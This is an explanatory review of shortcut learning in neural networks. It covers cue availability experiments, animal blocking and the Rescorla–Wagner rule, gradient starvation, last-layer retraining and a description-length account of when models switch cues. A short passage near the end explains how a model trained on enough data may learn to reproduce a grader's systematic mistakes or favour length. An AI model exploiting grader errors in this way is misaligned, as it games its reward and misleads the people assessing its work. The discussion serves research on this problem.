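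Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear cue, one three-slab cue and many irrelevant inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, gives the linear cue far more weight than the slab cue. They acknowledge that applying this explanation to real shortcuts is a conjecture.

### What an untrained network already represents

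*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested whether a network favours the cue that is easiest to decode before training. The images showed shapes in various colours and textures. In two standard image networks with random weights, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties always went together, so either predicted the label. With shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training. With shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. Both results match the order in the untrained networks, but two comparisons are not much evidence for a general rule. Decoding also shows which cue a network represents, which is not quite the same as which cue it uses.

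A further experiment directly measured how much a network used each cue. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first 16 contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and the rest contained a difficult cue, which required a parity calculation. The difficult cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue matched it, from 50% to 100%. They measured the network's use of each cue by testing it on data in which the other cue was uninformative.

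The networks relied on the difficult cue when the easy one was a poor predictor, but they switched to the easy cue before it became equally reliable. They already favoured the easy cue when it was 80% reliable. If the cues' errors are independent, an ideal learner at that point would follow the difficult cue whenever the two conflicted, and would be right in 9 out of 13 conflicts. However, the networks had only 256 training examples, which is very few for learning a parity rule.

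### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In that experiment a cue was either easy or difficult. Hermann and colleagues built a data generator with separate controls for a cue's availability and how well it predicted the label, so they could increase availability gradually while keeping predictiveness fixed.

The generator picks a label, +1 or −1, and then draws two hidden numbers, one for each cue. The shortcut is the more available cue, and the core cue is the more predictive one. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +*μ* for one label and −*μ* for the other. A cue indicates the label that matches its number's sign, so a larger *μ* makes the cue more predictive. For example, a *μ* of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%.

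The generator turns each of these two numbers into a list of 100 values by multiplying it by a fixed random direction and an amplification factor. It then adds the two lists, and the network receives only the sum. Doubling a cue's amplification doubles the size of its contribution to the input but doesn't change how often the cue is right. A second control, nesting, passes a cue through the layers of a random network, so a model has to undo more steps to recover it.

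To measure what a trained model relied on, the researchers tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers. Let *A*ₛ be the share of these points on which the model's answer agrees with the shortcut, and *A*꜀ the share on which it agrees with the core cue. Because the grid is balanced, their measure amounts to

reliance = |2*A*ₛ − 1| − |2*A*꜀ − 1|.

Shortcut reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core cue, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The cues disagree on half of the grid. Suppose a model follows both cues when they agree and follows the shortcut on 80% of the points where they disagree. It then agrees with the shortcut on 90% of all points and with the core cue on 60%. On a scale where 50% agreement is 0 and 100% is 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2, so the model's shortcut reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

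Some use of the shortcut can be correct. The cues are graded, so a strong signal from the less predictive cue should sometimes outweigh a faint signal from the more predictive one. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier for the same data. In most of their experiments, the core cue was 90% predictive and the two cues correlated at 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut is 85% predictive, the best classifier gives the core cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. A model that weighted the two equally would have zero reliance but a positive shortcut bias.

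When both cues were 90% predictive, deep networks relied more on the more available one. They favoured it even when it was less predictive if it was amplified enough, which in some cases meant a large amplification. In tests of network depth, the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the amplification of the core cue, and deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Placing the core cue under more nested layers also made networks rely more on the shortcut.

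A linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues derive the same contrast from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that even linear networks can favour a shortcut when examples of the same type vary enough.

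The researchers then put the two cues into images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one cue. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as its area grew from one to five times that of the square. At four times the area, the network relied more on the circle than the square even when the circle's colour was the less predictive cue. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the object does.

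A more realistic test used photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. The accuracy of the best possible classifier would have changed far less. Similarly, networks trained on photographs of celebrities to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

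In a direct test of availability with the bird pictures, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, turning the background grey, blurring it and adding noise all made networks rely more on the bird. Some of these changes may make the background less predictive as well as less available, because a network may no longer be able to tell land from water when enough of the background is missing or blurred. The shapes experiment avoids this problem, because a small circle shows its colour as clearly as a large one.

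### Parity as an adjustable cue

Parity is another way to adjust availability. Paren makes a cue harder to extract by lengthening its string of bits, and less predictive by making the string's answer wrong in a chosen share of examples. In a dataset with several cues, their strings sit side by side. Paren trained a small Transformer and a three-layer feed-forward network as classifiers on such data.

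With a single cue, longer and noisier parities were harder for both networks to learn. The feed-forward network could learn long parities if it had enough examples and little noise. When the cue was noisy, it often memorised the training examples, including the errors, and did badly on new ones. The Transformer was more likely to learn the parity rule despite the noise, but it had more trouble with long strings.

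When two cues were present, one always had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%. Paren varied the other's length between 6 and 12 bits and its predictivity between 50% and 100%. The more predictive cue was right whenever the less predictive one was, so a network gained nothing by combining them. With smaller datasets, the networks did not always use the more predictive cue. The Transformer was slightly better at using the 85% cue when the varied cue was noisier, and the feed-forward network was usually better at using the varied cue when it was reliable but long. With 80,000 examples or more, both networks learned to use the more predictive cue in every combination.

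This is more encouraging than the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept using a 95% cue when perfect ones were available. But the cues covered a narrow range of difficulty. Even the longest had only 12 bits, and both networks could learn a single noiseless parity of 16 bits from 8,000 examples. The Transformer also trained for longer on the larger datasets. When Paren fixed the number of training steps, the Transformer did best with a smaller dataset, because more varied examples slowed its learning.

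A harder experiment gave the network five weak cues and one perfect cue. Each weak cue was right 60% of the time and had 2, 4 or 6 bits, while the perfect cue had between 2 and 14 bits. If the weak cues make independent errors, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, so a network that misses the perfect cue is much less accurate than it could be.

With 8,000 training examples, both networks classified about 99.9% of the training data correctly but struggled to use the perfect cue once it reached 10 bits. They had memorised the examples for which the weak cues were wrong. An unlimited supply of new examples made memorising impossible. With this supply, the feed-forward network improved at every length, but the Transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000 examples. When the perfect cue was very complex, the Transformer failed to learn it with either kind of data.

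Slightly harder weak cues interfered more than the easiest ones, so an easier competitor does not always do more harm. The easiest weak cues had two bits each but depended on only one of them, which makes them about as available as a cue can be. With these weak cues, networks trained on 8,000 examples could still learn a perfect cue of 12 bits, and failed only at 14. One possible reason is that a network learns very easy cues quickly and can then learn from the examples those cues predict wrongly, but the experiment does not test this.

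Across the single-cue experiments, Transformers were on average less sensitive to noise and more sensitive to complexity than feed-forward networks. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same pattern. Transformers learned parity rules from noisy inputs, while LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, failed with even modest noise. But the Transformers usually failed on randomly chosen rules. When the inputs are noisy, the rule that best predicts the labels is often simpler than the true rule, and the Transformers tended to learn the simpler one.

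Architecture may not fully explain the difference Paren found. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network. It also trained with a lower learning rate and used two common methods for preventing memorisation, dropout and weight decay, which the feed-forward network did not. Those methods could account for some of the Transformer's resistance to noise. Paren did not intend a head-to-head comparison and chose the two sizes so that the tasks would be neither trivial nor impossible for either network. Both networks were small and started from random weights, whereas earlier training can change which cues a network picks up easily. In the bird experiments of Hermann and colleagues, for instance, networks already trained on a large collection of photographs responded differently to some of the changes in background from networks without that training.

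## How the cue learned first slows the other

When two cues predict the same reward, a learner that already predicts the reward from one of them makes few errors, so it learns little about the other. Psychologists studied this competition in animals decades before researchers noticed it in neural networks. The equation psychologists adopted is also a standard rule for training linear models. The animal experiments show the effect in its simplest form.

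### Overshadowing and blocking in animals

Ivan Pavlov presented an animal with a strong and a weak stimulus together before an outcome. The animal later responded to the strong stimulus by itself but not to the weak one, although it could learn the weak one when trained on it alone. Psychologists call this overshadowing.

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Leon Kamin tested how learning about one stimulus first affects learning about another. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Rats that expected the shock pressed less, so Kamin measured this expectation by dividing the number of presses during the stimulus by the total number during the stimulus and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the stimulus had no effect, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing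 during it.

| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Light and noise together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise, 16 times | Light and noise together, 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise, 24 times | None | 0.44 |

The first two groups both experienced the light followed by shock eight times. But the rats that had already learned about the noise responded to the light much like rats that had never seen it, an effect called blocking.

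The blocked rats pressed a little more when the light first joined the noise, so they had noticed it. Kamin suggested that they learned almost nothing about it because the shock no longer surprised them. To test this, he made the shock four times as strong once he added the light. The ratio for the light fell to 0.14, so these rats learned about it. Even in the standard experiment, blocking wasn't quite complete. When Kamin later paired the light alone with shock, blocked rats learned slightly faster than rats new to the light, and the whole advantage came from the first trial with both light and noise.

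Kamin thought overshadowing was blocking within a single stage of training. He paired the light with a faint noise from the start, and the rats ended with ratios of 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Other rats, trained on one stimulus at a time, learned the light well before the faint noise, so the light could have blocked the noise partway through training. With a stronger shock, rats learned every stimulus within a few trials, and the light no longer overshadowed the noise, which was as faint as before. The difference in learning speed seemed to matter more than the difference in intensity.

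Blocking may be less dependable in animals than its fame suggests. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) described 15 experiments on mice and rats that failed to produce it reliably, including a large, exact repeat of a published study, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*. Soto argued in response that existing theory predicts when blocking should fail, depending on whether the animal perceives both cues through the same sense. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. The dispute matters less for neural networks, because in simple models blocking follows from the algebra.

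### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea of surprise into an equation. In the notation of *How common is a common error term?*, it is

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*).

Here *V* is the strength of a cue's association with the outcome, and Δ*V* is its change on one trial. The cue's salience, *α*, sets how fast the animal learns about it, and *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The outcome can support a total strength of *λ*, and Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present. The bracketed term, *λ* − Σ*V*, is the prediction error. Sharp (2024) explains in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* that earlier equations gave each cue its own error, *λ* − *V*. Rescorla and Wagner made all the cues on a trial share a single error.

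Suppose two cues with saliences of 0.4 and 0.1 always appear together, and *λ* and *β* are both 1.

| After trial | Strength of the salient cue | Strength of the faint cue | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The faint cue would slowly climb to 1 if it were the only cue, but here it stops at 0.2 because the two cues together already fully predict the outcome. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates the consequence with a squirrel that could find fruit by a tree's distinctive shape or by its seasonal smell. The smell is more salient, so the squirrel learns to follow the smell and fails to recognise the tree out of season.

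Suppose the salient cue is trained alone until its strength reaches 1, and then the faint cue joins it. The error is zero, so the faint cue gains nothing, however many trials follow. If the first stage stops when the salient cue is at 0.6, the two cues split the remaining 0.4 in the same 4-to-1 ratio, and the faint cue ends at 0.08. Kamin found partial blocking in rats when he cut the first stage short. A stronger shock raises *λ* and creates a new error, which explains why the rats then learned about the light.

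Because the cues share an error, the rule also predicts that learned cues can weaken each other. If an animal learns two equally salient cues separately, the strength of each reaches 1. When the two then appear together, they predict twice the actual outcome, so the error is negative and both strengths should fall to 0.5, even though the outcome still follows every time. Sharp includes this among the findings that the rule predicted.

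The rule doesn't fit every result. It gives the faint cue the same 20% share however strong the shock is, but Kamin's overshadowing disappeared with a strong shock. Perhaps 20% of a much stronger association is enough to stop a rat pressing the bar. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point to a clearer failure in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. The rule can't explain why animals are slower to learn about a cue they have often met with no consequence.

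### Why a cue's scale counts twice

Sharp notes that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is mathematically identical to the Widrow–Hoff rule, a method for solving sets of linear equations. The Widrow–Hoff rule is gradient descent on a linear model. A short derivation shows what takes the place of salience in that model.

A linear model with two cues predicts *ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where each *x* is the size of a cue in the input and each *w* is a weight that the model learns. If training minimises half the squared error, each step changes a weight by

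Δ*wᵢ* = *ηxᵢ*(*y* − *ŷ*),

where *y* is the true reward and *η* is the learning rate. Both weights learn from the same error. But what matters for the prediction is a cue's contribution, *wᵢxᵢ*, and this changes by

Δ(*wᵢxᵢ*) = *ηxᵢ*²(*y* − *ŷ*).

The square of a cue's scale acts as its salience, because a larger input makes the cue's weight grow faster and also makes each unit of that weight contribute more to the prediction.

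With a reward of 1, cues of size 2 and 1, and a learning rate of 0.1, the two values of *ηx*² are 0.4 and 0.1, the same as the saliences in the table above. If both weights start at zero, the larger cue ends up supplying 80% of the prediction and the smaller one 20%. A cue three times as large as the other would supply 90%, and one ten times as large would supply 99%. Blocking also occurs here, because once the first cue predicts every reward, the error is zero and the second weight stops changing.

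This only happens because the cues always agree, so many pairs of weights fit the data equally well. If the cues sometimes disagree, a single pair of weights minimises the squared error, and gradient descent will eventually reach it whatever the cues' scales. That probably explains why linear models showed little bias towards an amplified cue in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, where the cues often disagreed. In a linear model, learning one cue first therefore changes the final weights only if the cues always agree. Otherwise it only delays reaching the best weights, although training may stop before then.

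### Gradient starvation in classifiers

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, the size of the learning signal from an example equals the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This is 1/(1 + *eᵐ*), where the margin *m* is the model's score in favour of the correct label.

| Margin on an example | Learning signal |
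|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.0003 |

An untrained model with a margin of zero gets a signal of 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. Once the first cue fits an example with a margin of 4, the signal falls to 0.018. All the cues in the example share this signal, so the model learns the second cue about 28 times more slowly than it could have at the start. Unlike squared error, cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the model keeps learning the second cue, but ever more slowly.

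The table also shows why exceptions to the first cue matter. If the first cue points the wrong way with the same strength, the margin is −4 and the signal is 0.982, about 55 times as large as on an example that the cue fits. Five such exceptions among 100 examples would supply almost three times as much signal as the other 95. The network can learn the second cue from that signal, but it can also memorise the exceptions, as happened in the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

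*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature uses up most of the training signal, so the network learns the rarer one slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. It gives the example of a network that learns from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no errors from which it could learn chess.

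Pezeshki and colleagues' main theorem concerns a very wide network trained on two classes with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. They treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights. A "feature" here is a mathematically defined direction, which need not match anything a person would name. The two features in the theorem differ in strength and are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both. Using an approximation, the researchers proved that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one, though not necessarily to zero.

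They then tested ordinary networks. In one task, the points of two classes formed interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents apart just enough for a straight line to fit between them, and the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate. It still did not learn the curved boundary when they trained it for longer, changed its architecture or applied several standard methods against overfitting.

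Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which limits the margin the network builds on the first cue. In their coloured-digit test, the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. The digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, because a quarter of them were wrong. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one with the penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The penalised network had still learned the colour, but its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour.

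This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because colour was the more reliable cue in training and an ideal learner would also have followed it and failed the test. The penalty helped because it made the network rely more evenly on both cues, and the less reliable cue was the intended one. The researchers also used the test conditions to choose the penalty's strength, which they acknowledge is not normally possible. On photographs of celebrities, a tuned version of the penalty raised accuracy at recognising hair colour in the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%. Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men. Average accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

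### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one example also changes a network's output on others. For instance, a step on a picture of a cow in a field will probably change the output for other green pictures. The neural tangent kernel is a table that shows, for each pair of examples, how strongly a step on one changes the output for the other. In extremely wide networks, the table hardly changes during training, so researchers can use it to calculate in advance what the network will learn and how fast.

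The calculation splits the labels into patterns across the examples, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. One pattern might be "positive on water, negative on land". Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly training steps on different examples reinforce one another in learning it. With squared error, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as *e*^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is training time and *λ* now stands for the eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the network still has 63% of the slower pattern to learn when only 1% of the faster one remains.

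Lim and colleagues showed in February 2026 why a shortcut tends to be one of the patterns a network learns quickly. They analysed a linear network on data that form clusters, such as land birds on land. Most examples were in clusters where the shortcut holds. Patterns aligned with these large clusters have larger eigenvalues, because more examples push the network in the same direction.

Learning a pattern first does not mean relying on it most in the end, so they also calculated the weights after training. In the simplest case, the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions. The size of the weight on a cluster's direction is then

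*w* = *πd*/(*s* + *πd*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *d* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *s* is the average variance within clusters. Take *d* = 1 and compare a cluster that holds 45% of the data with one that holds 5%. If *s* is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.048, a ratio of about 6.5. If *s* is only 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, and the advantage of the large cluster almost disappears.

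These are the weights that minimise the average squared error, so they don't depend on which pattern the network learned first, and longer training would not change them. This limits what gradient starvation can explain and how much its proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, can help. Lim and colleagues proved that spectral decoupling leaves the relative weights unchanged under squared error. Under cross-entropy, a very strong penalty makes the network behave as if it had trained on squared error, and the shortcut can still dominate.

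They also used the kernel to measure availability in a ResNet-18 already trained on other photographs. On pictures of birds and celebrities, the shortcut labels fitted the kernel's top patterns better than the true labels did. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so this test is partly circular. In a test on handwritten digits, which avoids this problem, the measured availability of a patch in the corner of each image increased as they enlarged the patch. Their proofs cover only linear networks and idealised clusters, and they note that how fast a network learns a pattern and the pattern's final weight can diverge when the centres of the clusters lie at very different distances from zero.

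### Recovering a suppressed cue

Despite gradient starvation, a network often does learn the slower cue but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on the pictures of land and water birds, then replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, which on the original pictures is the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

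| How often the background matched the bird in training | Original pictures | Bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any mismatched backgrounds and did very badly on mismatched pictures. Yet when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey, which scored 95.5%. A conflict test would have shown that the third network relied heavily on the background, but not how well it could recognise birds without it.

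The last layer of a classifier is a linear model that adds up the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set in which all the groups were equally common. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the bird pictures and from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour. It also rose in two language tasks, by 8.8 points for judging whether one sentence contradicts another and by 14.5 points for detecting toxic comments. Average accuracy fell in all four tasks, by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

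These networks had all been pretrained on large collections of images or text, so they may have learned features of birds before the two cues competed. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second object, much like those Shah and colleagues used. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in the worst mismatched group. Even so, a new linear classifier trained on their internal features identified the lower object well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing.

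It could not do so when the lower object was a car or a truck, the hardest of the three. The network seems to have learned too little about the second cue for retraining to recover it. But when the digit was wrong on 1% of the training images, the new classifier could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. This agrees with the calculation above, in which each exception carries far more signal than an example the first cue already fits.

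Hermann and Lampinen found that training on one cue could make another harder to decode, so suppression can reach the earlier layers too. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the same. A standard image network followed an object's shape rather than its texture on 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Most of the possible increase in the use of shape therefore required new features.

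Later results are also mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up by Izmailov and others that found ordinary training produced features about as useful as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. Another follow-up, by Qiu and others, retrained the last layer without a balanced set, instead giving more weight to held-out examples that were difficult for the network. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the original method on medical data. They found that retraining could improve accuracy for the worst group, but the retrained classifiers were still susceptible to shortcuts.

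## How the amount of data trades ease against reliability

A network may follow an easy cue when trained on few examples but a harder, more reliable one when trained on many. Paren's networks always used the more predictive of two parity cues once trained on 80,000 examples. In Marty and colleagues' theory of when this switch happens, training is treated as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. They work out which cue gives that description for a given amount of data.

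### Rule cost and error cost

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains this kind of description with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels. Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule that predicts the labels, then whatever Bob needs to correct the rule's errors.

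A rule gives each possible label a probability. If the true label has probability *q*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *q* bits to send it. That is 0.014 bits at a probability of 99%, one bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. If a cue is right 89% of the time and the rule follows it with 89% confidence, each label takes 0.5 bits on average. This average is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits.

Over *N* examples, the expected length of the whole message is

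*L* + *N*(*h* + *d*).

Here *L* is the rule's description length. Encoding the randomness that no rule could predict takes *h* bits per example, and using this rule instead of the best possible predictor adds *d* bits per example. Since *h* is the same for every rule, the rule with the smallest *L* + *Nd* gives the shortest message.

Alice pays for the rule once but pays for its errors on every example, so a complex rule is worth sending only if there are enough examples. Write *L*ₛ and *d*ₛ for the costs of a shortcut, and *L*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ for those of the intended rule. The two messages are equally long when *L*ₛ + *Nd*ₛ = *L*ᵢ + *Nd*ᵢ, which gives

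crossover = (*L*ᵢ − *L*ₛ)/(*d*ₛ − *d*ᵢ).

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to state, and the intended rule takes 5,100 bits but is never wrong. If the shortcut is right 89% of the time, the intended rule saves 0.5 bits per example, so it gives the shorter message beyond 5,000/0.5 = 10,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99.4% of the time, the intended rule saves only 0.05 bits per example, so it gives the shorter message only beyond 100,000 examples.

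| Examples | Total bits, shortcut right 89% | Total bits, shortcut right 99.4% | Total bits, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 600 | 5,100 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 50,100 | 5,100 |

With fewer than about 100 examples, Alice would send fewer bits by transmitting the raw labels, at one bit each, than by using any rule. Marty and colleagues similarly see memorising a very small dataset as the option that takes the fewest bits when there is too little data to justify a rule.

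If two cues predict the labels equally well, there is no crossover, and the model learns the simpler one however much data it has. Shah and colleagues found this when every cue predicted the labels perfectly. Random errors in the labels increase the amount of data needed to reach the crossover. If 10% of the labels flip at random, the intended rule's advantage over the 89% shortcut shrinks from 0.5 to 0.23 bits per example, which moves the crossover from 10,000 examples to about 22,000, assuming the noise doesn't change the number of bits needed to state either rule.

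The saving also depends on how often the cues disagree. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a rule that helps on only a small share of cases improves the average in proportion to that share. For example, a rule that saves five bits on 1% of examples saves an average of 0.05 bits per example. It would make up a difference of 5,000 bits after 100,000 examples, including 1,000 separating examples.

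### When more data helps and when it hurts

If the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule but less reliable, more data makes a model more likely to learn the intended rule. An example is a classifier that recognises water birds by the water. The crossover is then the minimum amount of data needed to train a robust model. More varied training data lowers this minimum, because the shortcut fails more often in it.

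More data can also lead a model away from the intended rule if a more complex cue predicts the labels better. Suppose that X-rays come from two hospitals, and a mark in the corner means "ill" at one and "healthy" at the other. The mark alone reveals little, but a model that could recognise the hospital from other details of the image could interpret the mark, and might predict the labels better than a model that used only the lungs. Recognising the hospital takes extra bits, so with a moderate amount of data, the rule that uses only the lungs gives the shortest message. With enough data, the more complex rule gives a shorter one, and the model may then fail at a third hospital.

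Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a model on the intended rule. But the limit would be hard to choose, because the complex rule is also more accurate on ordinary held-out data. A switch to that rule would look like an improvement on the usual test.

They do not discuss graders, but an artifact that predicts a grader's mistakes can plausibly belong to this harmful case. Such an artifact predicts the reward better than correctness does, and it may be more complex, since it can require both a way to assess the work and a model of what the grader overlooks.

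In the example above, suppose the grader makes systematic errors in 1% of cases, and a rule that reproduces them takes 20,000 bits more than the intended rule. The intended rule now needs 0.081 bits per example for corrections. Its total falls below that of the 89% shortcut at about 12,000 examples, and the rule that reproduces the grader's errors has the lowest total beyond about 250,000. If the grader errs in only 0.1% of cases, this second threshold rises to about 1.75 million. This fits the view of Christiano and colleagues that trainers can tolerate fewer errors the more examples they use. It is also consistent with the results of Burns and colleagues, whose student models copied more of their supervisors' errors as training continued.

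But an artifact can be simpler than the intended feature and also predict the reward better. Length, for instance, is easy to measure, and it is highly predictive if a grader nearly always prefers the longer answer. In such cases, the intended rule would not give the shortest message, however much data there was.

### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was 5 or higher. Each digit was red or green, and the images came from two sources, which the researchers call environments. In one environment, red went with the label "high" and green with "low", while the other had the reverse pairing.

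In some experiments, the right-hand column of pixels in each image also contained a watermark, one of 50 random patterns that appeared only in that image's environment. A network that memorised which environment each of the 100 patterns came from could work out what the colour meant. The researchers also changed some labels at random in these experiments, so the digit was no longer a perfect cue.

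| Cue | Accuracy without watermarks | Accuracy with watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Digit shape | 100% | 85% |
| Colour and watermark together | – | 100% |

The theory implies that a model trained without watermarks switches from colour to the digit as the data increase, and that adding watermarks leads the model to switch away from the digit later, as the data increase further.

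To predict where these switches would happen, the researchers had to know how many bits a network needs for each rule. Counting the bits in the network's weights would give far too high a figure. Blier and Ollivier calculated that a million weights, at 32 bits each, would take about 200 times as many bits as the 50,000 labels of a standard image dataset.

Blier and Ollivier recommended prequential coding, which never sends the weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels, and both of them train on it. Their networks can now partly predict the next block, so Alice needs fewer bits to send it. They continue until Bob has every label, and he can then train the same final network as Alice. With this method, they compressed the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits from 199,000 bits to 4,100.

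That total includes both the rule and its errors. To isolate the rule, Marty and colleagues subtract the number of bits the labels would have taken if Alice and Bob had started with the final network. Suppose each label takes 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.6 for the next 100, 0.3 for the next 100 and 0.2 from then on. The first three batches take 80, 40 and 10 extra bits, so the rule takes 130 bits.

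By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. A parity rule that a person could specify in 14 bits takes a network about 50,000 bits if it has to guess on 50,000 examples before learning the rule. The number of bits depends on the learner as well as the rule, and Donoway and colleagues note that even two training algorithms for the same network can give different values.

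The researchers estimated how hard each rule was to learn by training networks on images in which they had shuffled everything except the relevant cue. This kept the estimate independent of which cue a network used when both were available. They also treated partly trained networks as candidate rules, because some rough features of a digit are easier to learn than its full shape.

They then trained new networks on the original images, using datasets of many sizes. They measured how much the networks relied on each cue by shuffling one cue at a time, as Vashisht and colleagues did. The observed crossover was the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

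The switches happened about where the theory predicted. Without watermarks, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when data were plentiful. With watermarks, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell.

When the researchers made the colour less reliable, networks switched to the digit with less data. When they made the digit less reliable, networks also needed less data to switch from it to the watermark. Adding more watermark patterns delayed that second switch, as expected for a more complex rule. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which the correlation alone doesn't show, because predictions that were always double the observed sizes would correlate perfectly too.

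### Limits and related evidence

The theory compares rules that use separate cues, so it predicts a sudden switch from one rule to another. The networks changed gradually, perhaps because a network near the crossover can use part of each cue. Marty and colleagues also note that real tasks usually have several partly reliable cues that interact, and a model may blend them without any one dominating. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating a rule's cost requires training a new network at each of many dataset sizes.

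The theory and experiments cover only supervised learning, in which the labelled examples are fixed in advance. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produces the outputs it learns from, so its data change during training. The theory also has no term for training time, which affected whether more data helped Paren's Transformer.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar trade-off in small Transformers. In one task, each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, each with a different mixture. A model could predict the next ball by counting the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or by memorising the training urns and working out which one the balls came from. Memorising predicts better on the training urns but is more complex. With a moderate number of urns, the Transformers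 first behaved as if they were counting and later as if they had memorised the urns.

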